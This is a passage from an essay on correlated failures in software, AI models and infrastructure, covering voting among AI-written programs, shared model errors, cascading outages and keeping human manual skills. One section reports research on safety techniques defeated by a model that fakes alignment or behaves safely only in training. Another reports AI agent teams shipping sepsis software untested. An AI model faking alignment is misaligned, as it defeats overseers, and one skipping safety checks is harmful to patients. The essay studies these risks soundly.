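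The critics are right that a vote gives a wrong answer only if most of the programs make the same error. If their wrong answers differ, the system can detect the disagreement and stop. Swedish railways ran two programs this way around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. Knight and Leveson counted a system that gives no answer as having failed, which is right for an aircraft in flight but too strict for a train that can wait.

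Voting reduced failures in the 1986 experiment even though the programs shared some of them. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one.

Such gains are hardest to prove where safety matters most. American regulators expect critical airliner systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at this level.

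*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 27 made no errors in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, but many made the same mistake in geometry. They were asked about the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

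Voting in groups of three cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131. More than half of that 387 came from one very poor program, which any two good programs would outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because voting cannot remove an error that most of the programs share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems. Three-program votes achieved 43% of the gain they would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three.

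### Models that make the same mistakes

When many organisations adopt the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm is the most accurate one available. Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm has to take that ranking's second choice. If it used its own, slightly less accurate ranking, it would often get its own first choice, who may be better. But each firm may do best for itself by using the shared ranking, so both adopt it and together hire worse people.

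Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable.

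Models that have nothing else in common can also give the same wrong answer because it seems plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this when they compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 means the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to remove about half of the shared failure beyond chance.

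A rough formula converts correlated models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another. A customer who buys a second opinion from another company may therefore get little protection.

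Copies of one model are an even worse choice. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of Claude models on the card game Hanabi, where they had to work out what a teammate was thinking. All three observers of a teammate were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives a limit for votes among copies that resembles the beta-factor floor. If a share of errors affects every copy at once, adding copies cannot reduce the error rate below that share.

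Correlations between pairs can also understate the chance that every model fails. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two of them are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as under full independence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of similar size. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Choosing among the models' answers therefore could not have scored above 94.8%, whatever the method. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared failures.

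### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers combine several techniques to keep their models from causing harm, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined whether these techniques would fail in the same conditions. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%. The beta-factor model with β at 0.1 gives about 1%, which is a tenth of the 10% figure but 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

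Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three. In one, the model pretends to share its developers' aims. In another, it behaves safely in training but dangerously in new situations, which they think could defeat six of the seven techniques.

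Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Each covers weaknesses of the other. But in five of the seven conditions only one of the two would work, so if Dung and Mai have misjudged that one, the combination would fail. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and its ratings are not always consistent. For example, they warn in the text that a technique called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the summary table they rate it as prone to neither. The analysis is a good reason to test techniques for shared weaknesses, but it does not measure how often they would fail together.

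### Extra checkers who check less

A team can miss a problem that each of its members could have found alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine on the same work, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

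With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each agent in a team wrote one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in this task, but much less in a second one, recommending news articles. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change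 any part of the program, and to have the manager give everyone a written statement of the safety requirements.

The beta-factor model does not account for this problem because it assumes that adding a unit leaves the others as reliable as before. In these experiments, the same AI model was more careful when it worked alone. Replacing some of the agents with another company's model might reduce shared errors, but it would not by itself make any agent responsible for the whole program. The experiments used only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

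### People as a different kind of backup

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally to receive the fix. A spare computer was no help if it had received the same update. Staff had to repair many machines by hand. If each repair took ten minutes, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 1.4 million hours.

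The update could not disable the people who made the repairs. People and programs fail for different reasons, so a person can be a useful backup even for a more accurate machine. People get tired, lose concentration and forget procedures, which programs do not, but a program may stop at a rare input that a clerk would type in without difficulty.

Having a person check a machine's work catches fewer errors once the person starts to rely on the machine. Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of cases and a person on 20%, independently, and someone investigates whenever they disagree. Errors get through only on the 1% of cases where both are wrong. Now suppose the person begins to accept the program's answer half the time without checking. The person's own error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, which would look like an improvement to a manager who measured only that. But both are now wrong on 3% of cases,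 up from 1%.

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener and colleagues (2021) had people classify images with or without advice from an AI. The advice made individuals more accurate, but it made their answers more alike and reduced what the researchers call unique human knowledge, meaning what people know and the AI does not. In simulations based on these data, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

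A later test outside the laboratory was inconclusive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of three AI models, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant AI influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only the change from early November to February, before the three models were released and when few forecasters can have relied on AI for long. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

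People can also make the same errors as a machine without deferring to it. The crew of Air France 447 depended on the same airspeed probes as the autopilot, so both got wrong readings when the probes were blocked. Trainees who all learn from one program may pick up its errors. If it overlooks an unusual kind of tumour, they may overlook that tumour too, even when they work alone, and a hospital that asks several of them for a second opinion would get the same mistake several times.

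### What diversity costs

Writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). AI agents have made the writing much cheaper, but someone still has to test each version, update it when the specification changes and fix its security holes. Staff also have to know every version well enough to repair it. The software that takes a vote among the versions' outputs can itself become a single point of failure.

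Comparing two programs also makes the system stop more often. If each program fails independently once in a thousand cases and the system halts when they disagree, it halts about once in 500 cases. A railway may accept that, but at a robotaxi company whose assistants already have a backlog, the extra stops would add to it.

Diversity can also mean accepting weaker components. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. A vote can do worse than the best model even when the models' errors are fully independent. If the best of three such models is wrong 5% of the time and the other two are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.6% of the time.

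Hossain and colleagues found that the value of weaker models depended on the task. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. With 300 questions, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an organisation that tests a mixed group only on familiar work may reject one that would do better on unfamiliar work.

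The money might also be better spent on other safeguards. Knight and Leveson noted that only one university experiment had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing or formal verification. For many organisations, a cheaper form of diversity is to update different computers at different times. If a company had kept half of its computers one update behind, CrowdStrike's fault would have stopped only the other half. But security updates often close holes that attackers are already using, so the half that waits stays exposed for longer.

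## How a local failure spreads to other systems

In a cascade, each failure helps to cause the next, so a fault in one place can stop equipment that has nothing wrong with it. The computer crashes from CrowdStrike's faulty update were not a cascade, because the update crashed each computer separately and no crash caused another.

### Four routes

When a machine stops, its work usually moves to other machines. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If one fails, the other nine receive about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive 100 each, which is all they can handle. If a third fails, the remaining seven receive about 114 each, and they all fail. Because the group keeps working after the first two failures, someone who had seen only those could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

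Otherwise unrelated organisations may also depend on the same service, such as electricity or email, and lose it at the same time. In other cases a system keeps running but no longer gets the data it needs, or works from old data. In the British failure of 2023, for example, stored flight plans went out of date as aircraft changed course.

A local failure spreads most slowly through stocks and staff. A delay uses up spare parts, hospital beds or crews' permitted working hours, and the shortage then delays other work. These delays can continue after engineers have repaired the original fault.

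### Slack and dependence

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. A system is complex in this sense if its parts affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time, stock or staff between them. Aircraft in flight, for example, are more tightly coupled to air traffic control than aircraft waiting to depart, which can stay on the ground for hours.

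Perrow's theory gives no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it cannot predict how often accidents will happen. After an accident, almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled. Critics also pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to fit Perrow's description but have had few serious accidents. The idea of coupling is still useful because managers can change how tightly a system is coupled by adding or removing slack.

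*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents a mathematical model of two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node, such as a power station, needs one particular partner in the other network and a connection to the largest surviving group of nodes in its own network. When nodes fail in one network, their partners in the other fail too, which cuts off more nodes there, and so on.

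Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per node, and a share *p* of the first network survives the initial damage. The share *P* of nodes still working at the end then satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, a single network's working core shrinks gradually and disappears once about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two dependent networks collapse once about 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost none, so operators who expected a gradual decline would get little warning.

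The model leaves out backup supplies, repairs and people, and every node in it depends on a partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Connections can also prevent cascades, because grid controllers need communications to detect and reduce an overload. The result shows the risk of one kind of dependence, but its percentages do not apply to any real grid.

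### When a cascade dies out

A simpler calculation shows what people contribute. Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and the total has no limit.

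If people contain a share *h* of failures before they spread, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *h*). The table uses an *R* of 1.5.

| Share people contain (h) | Further failures per failure | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.2 | No limit |

In this example, people have to contain more than a third of failures to stop the cascade from growing. The general threshold is 1 − 1/*R*. If an organisation's staff went from containing 50% of failures to containing 40%, its average cascade would grow from 4 failures to 10, which managers might put down to bad luck. A further drop to 30% would fall below the threshold. Losing human backup can therefore turn a local failure into a systemic one even if the machines remain just as reliable.

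Chance can hide the danger for a long time. Suppose people contain 20% of failures, and the number of further failures caused by each of the others follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About three-quarters of cascades will still die out. An organisation then has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing five in a row die out, and could easily conclude that its safeguards work.

The calculation assumes that *R* and *h* stay constant, that failures spread independently and that plenty of working systems remain. In practice, *R* falls when few systems are left to fail, which limits the total number of failures. *R* can also jump, as it does among the ten servers, where the first two failures cause no others and the third causes seven. People can raise *R* too, as Knight Capital's engineers did with their attempted repair.

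The share of failures that staff can contain also depends on how many they face at once. Suppose they can contain half of all failures, but never more than ten at a time. With *R* at 1.5, the cascade shrinks as long as fewer than 30 failures are active at once. Above 30, the staff contain less than a third of them, and the cascade grows.

### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control, and a contractor, L3Harris, maintains its communications network. On 13 November 2026 an L3Harris technician was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, to connect older equipment to a new fibre-optic line.

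FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. The technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned, he did not know that a fault in the fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and across the network.

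Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights. The trouble affected both primary and backup lines, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, "out of an abundance of caution" in the words of its *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and let them resume at 8:15 p.m.

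About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and they landed safely. Controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that had kept working. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said they had followed "well-known procedures", according to Boston 25 News' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*. The ground stop also helped by keeping more aircraft from taking off. The landings are good evidence that practised people can manage with damaged equipment, but they do not show how controllers would have coped without any radar or radio.

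L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a site in Amarillo, Texas, where another recently installed router had malfunctioned. Technicians then turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. These steps reduced *R* within the network, while the controllers and pilots kept the network's failure from causing a collision.

The disruption to airlines took longer to contain. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day and the tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, though some of the cancellations had other causes. Airlines cancelled more than 6,150 flights the next day, partly because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, according to NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026). JetBlue cancelled nearly 45% of its schedule. Officials said they had no evidence that AI was involved.

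The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says the change from copper to fibre made worse. It says it has asked the router manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes the device worked as the installer had configured it and says it has received no such request. Hanson (2026) points out in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris did not name the manufacturer it had asked. Cisco made the older routers, so both companies' statements about the request could be true.

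On 2 December Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight. He also accused the company of failing to hand over network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to view the logs at its headquarters since 14 November, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). A poor installation and an incompatibility could both have contributed, but neither would explain why one site could disrupt flights across most of the country. Bedford acknowledged that the network had a vulnerability the FAA still had to fix.

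Officials said that technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times before without any problems. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 23 with that record. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so if it changed nothing else, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean three or four such events. The FAA has suspended further installations.

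### Microsoft's email outage

The day before the ground stop, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Servers were failing automated health checks and dropping out of service, which overloaded the others. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concluded that a hidden software defect had made the servers unresponsive. Microsoft had at first suspected the component that processes the checks, according to Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026). A fault there would have meant that the checks were removing healthy servers.

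Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix for its network gateways, the servers that connect users to many of its services. Under heavy load, processes on a gateway server delayed one another while waiting for the same resource. Microsoft's tests missed this because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. The load on 12 November was therefore outside the tested range, although the software had run worldwide for more than three months.

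Three conditions exposed the defect. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Microsoft said these conditions together would have been harmless without the defect.

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come mainly from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*.

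| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the shared gateway |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that missing servers, and not extra traffic, are causing the overload |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | Exchange Online is working again |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident over |

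Isolated servers began to fail in some regions in the hours after the Teams traffic moved, but the failures did not spread widely until demand peaked. This fits an *R* that started below 1 and rose above it as the load grew. Each failed server's traffic went to other servers with the same defect, so the outage combined a shared fault with a cascade.

More than 80% of North American servers were unresponsive at the worst point, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. If all the traffic had stayed in the region, the remaining servers would have had to carry at least five times their usual share. Instead, the system sent it to other continents, and the failures spread there.

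The defect disabled servers across the fleet in less than two hours, but Microsoft took three hours from the alert to work out that missing servers had caused the overload. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. Amanda Silver, a corporate vice-president, described a "fog of war" and blamed diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. More skill might have helped, but the engineers also lacked a shared understanding of what was happening.

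Silver also passed on a colleague's remark that the component had about ten years of "acceptable failures". Even if past failures stayed small, that is weak evidence that the next one will stay small, especially if the load is growing.

Microsoft has ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes of the outage and has not blamed AI-written code, so the outage is not evidence of comprehension debt.

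The effects went far beyond email. Some British health services cancelled operations and some staff used paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Japanese civil servants and courts in Singapore also had trouble. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. These organisations were all affected because they had bought the same service, and the harm to each depended partly on whether its staff could work without it.

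### Barriers that need no skilled person

Some barriers stop a cascade automatically. A circuit breaker disconnects a wire that carries too much current, and a software circuit breaker stops requests to a service that keeps failing. A load limit rejects work beyond what a system can handle. Isolation divides a system into compartments so that a failure in one cannot reach the others.

Automatic barriers act within seconds and do not depend on skills that fade with disuse, so they are most valuable where people can contain few failures. If a barrier blocks a share *b* of the spread that people miss, *R* becomes *R*(1 − *h*)(1 − *b*). In the earlier example, where people contained only 20% of failures, each failure caused an average of 1.2 more. A barrier that blocked half of those would reduce that average to 0.6 and the average total to 2.5 failures.

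The barriers meant to contain a failure can also fail. Microsoft had divided its gateway into thousands of compartments, but a separate problem kept the barriers between them from stopping the cascade, according to a post by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes a similar failure at the company in October 2025. A software bug let a bad configuration change past Microsoft's safeguards, many machines in its content delivery network dropped out, and the traffic they had been handling slowed regions that the original fault had not affected.

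Safeguards can spread harm even when they work as designed. A circuit breaker protects a power line by disconnecting it, which shifts its current onto other lines. Microsoft's gateways redirected users away from failed servers, which is the right response to a few failures but made a widespread overload worse. Another automatic safeguard had moved the Teams traffic to the shared gateway in response to a routing problem in the eastern United States. Later that day, switching gateways again let Teams recover well before Exchange Online, which had no other gateway to use.

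Load limits cause trouble if refused users keep trying. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 120 new ones every second. It refuses 20 in the first second. If refused users try again every second, the server receives 140 requests in the next second and about 1,300 a second after a minute, although only 120 of them are new. Engineers can reduce the number of retries by making programs wait longer after each refusal before trying again.

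Isolation also has a drawback, because isolated compartments cannot share load. Suppose a company has ten regions, and each has one overload a year that would stop it. With strict isolation, there are ten regional outages a year. If the regions share their load, neighbours might absorb 99 out of every 100 overloads, while the hundredth brings down all ten regions. All ten would then fail together about once in ten years, which averages one regional outage a year. Sharing is therefore better unless a regional outage does more than ten times as much harm when all ten regions fail together. That is unlikely for a film-streaming service but possible for hospitals, which send patients to one another in an emergency.

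Capping how much load regions share keeps most of the benefits of both sharing and isolation. Neighbours accept extra work up to their spare capacity and refuse the rest, so a badly overloaded region fails alone. Microsoft plans something similar, with smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and a different response when Teams has trouble, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* reports that the company also plans to deliberately drop some load during an overload.

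Even with good barriers, people may have to restart the failed system. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not restore so many unresponsive servers, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Engineers had to find the defect and write a fix. They then took large groups of servers out of service, restarted them, applied the fix, restarted them again and returned them to use.

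## Keeping people able to take over, and testing that they can

Microsoft had no manual way to deliver email while its engineers repaired the servers. In some industries, people can still do the work when the computers are down, and two cyberattacks gave them reason to do so.

### Ukraine's electricity companies in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Staff watched the cursors move across their screens. CyOTE, an American programme on the security of energy systems, says in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) that the attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers, ruined devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded one company's call centre with fake calls.

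Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a security-training institute, found that the companies restored all service within three to six hours. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, had reconnected every customer by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the attack began.

The crews could already run the grid manually because they did so during ordinary repairs. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who took part in the investigation, recall that the operators still knew how to do this and were used to equipment failures such as lightning damage. E&E News reported that the substations also still had Soviet-era manual controls.

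Closing breakers by hand suited people better than typing flight plans did in the British failure of 2023. One visit can restore a substation's supply because a closed breaker stays closed, whereas hundreds of new flight plans arrived every hour. But people had to keep running the grid without automation long after power was restored. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode, and Lee and Conway write that the utilities lost their automation for almost a year.

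A larger or more automated grid might not recover as fast. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, they can restore 50 substations in five hours, but 500 would take them 50 hours. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is harder for a company whose staff are scattered across several states. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes how American utilities have since worked on ways to run the grid without digital systems, including keeping manual switch handles. The handles are useful only if the utilities also keep enough people who know which substations to go to and which switches to turn.

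### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Around midnight on 19 March 2019, malicious software began encrypting files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, a worker in Hungary realised what was happening two hours later and followed a written procedure to take the whole network offline. Knight Capital's staff had no such procedure for disconnecting their router.

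Four of Hydro's five business areas kept production close to normal, some with much more manual work. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which makes parts by pushing hot metal through shaped dies, was running at half capacity two days after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) put output at 80–85% in three of Extruded Solutions' four units and 40–50% in the other, Building Systems, which had been almost at a standstill two days earlier. These figures overstate what people achieved by hand, because staff were also installing clean computers during those days.

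Some Norsk Hydro plants had people who remembered working on paper. In *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, Briggs (2019) reports that retired employees volunteered to return. At Magnor in Norway, they helped print and sort orders.

Workers often lacked information more than skill. Those at the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, could still run the presses, but without the order system they did not know what to make or which of more than 50,000 dies to use. They called customers to ask for the orders again, and sales staff carried paper copies to the factory floor. A plant in Belgium did better because a sales manager had happened to print the whole order book a few hours before anyone identified the attack, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. A team in Hamburg had printed its list of 16,000 spare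 parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan.

The attack still cost about 800 million kroner. Jo De Vliegher, the chief information officer, credited the recovery to employees who worked overtime and weekends without complaint. He thought a company whose employees were unwilling to do so might not survive.

Both cases were attacks with unmistakable signs, such as a ransom note or a cursor moving by itself. An AI system going wrong on unfamiliar inputs may fail silently, so the cases are little evidence of whether people would notice. But in either kind of failure, once people know that they cannot trust the automation, they need the skill to take over, equipment that works by hand, and up-to-date information that they can read without the failed system.

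### Practising on the real job

Airlines have the most developed advice on keeping a manual skill alive. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages them to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, with and without the various automatic aids. The captain should decide when conditions are suitable. The document advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but it also shows that the regulator had no specific amount of practice to recommend.

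The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights after carefully assessing the conditions. Neither regulator's advice is binding. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. Testing pilots from airlines at both extremes, and adjusting for their experience, would be a good way to learn how much practice is enough.

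Pilots may not practise hand flying even when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that pilots avoid hand flying because recorders flag any deviation, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. About 30% admitted to limited knowledge of how well their own pilots flew by hand. The survey was small and measured managers' opinions, so it does not establish the "crisis" in the title. Fear of recorders could plausibly discourage practice in any workplace that logs mistakes, and an employer could reduce it by keeping minor errors made during declared practice out of disciplinary files.

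Other employers can leave part of the work to people permanently and rotate staff through it. The share they leave limits how many people they can keep competent:

manual capacity ≈ share of work left to people ÷ share of a full-time job that each person needs to stay in practice

If people do 5% of the work and each must spend a fifth of full-time hours on it to stay competent, the employer can keep enough skilled people to do 25% of the work in an outage, assuming they work as fast as staff did before automation. Sharing that 5% equally among all staff would be fair, but nobody would get enough practice. Employers seldom know how much practice their own staff need, and it will be less for simple tasks than for difficult ones.

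AI-free periods also mean worse service for customers. If colonoscopy software adds 8 percentage points to detection, as in the trials, a doctor who works unaided in one examination out of ten loses about 0.8 points of that gain overall. The results from Yokohama, where doctors kept working both with and without AI, are mildly encouraging, but neither they nor the simulation by Park and colleagues is a sound basis for scheduling AI-free periods.

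A tool that asks users for their own answer before showing the machine's can give them practice without withholding help. A radiologist could read a scan, record a finding and then see what the software marked. The evidence for this exact design is indirect. In the Turkish school experiment, the chatbot that gave hints protected pupils' learning but did not improve it. Trying first takes time, so an employer might require it for one case in ten. The employer could then use the recorded first answers to check whether unaided accuracy was falling, which the accounting firm whose staff forgot its tax rules had no way to do.

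Keeping former experts on call is cheaper than any of these methods, and Hydro's pensioners were a real help. But the last people who did the job by hand will eventually be too old to step in, and those still available may know an earlier version of the process.

### Training for faults that nobody foresaw

Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies for faults that no simulator can reproduce. A trainee can learn to put the system into a state that is safe whatever caused the fault, compare independent readings to decide which to trust, and change one thing at a time. Those habits would have helped Knight Capital's engineers, whose attempted repair made the failure worse.

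In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had 10 pilots practise handling control problems in an unpredictable and varied way, using an aircraft model that was largely unfamiliar to them. They concluded that this practice transferred better to unexpected situations than the predictable practice given to a comparison group. The study gives some support for varying the exercises, but the groups were small. The researchers also had to invent the surprise themselves, so the study cannot establish how pilots would cope with a fault that no trainer had imagined.

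The FAA document also warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. It also reports that, in accidents and incidents, pilots facing something abnormal tend to make errors in thinking more than in moving the controls. An employer could make its own tests unexpected by asking someone outside the training team to write the faults and keep them secret.

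### A 72-hour test

One proposal is that chemical plants should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice, with a target for regaining control, such as holding the process steady within 30 minutes. A hypothetical scenario in the proposal illustrates what a test might uncover. Operators switch off the AI that has been adjusting a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer, and one junior operator has never run it without the AI. Existing chemical plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down without AI, so a failed test should result in lost production rather than deaths.

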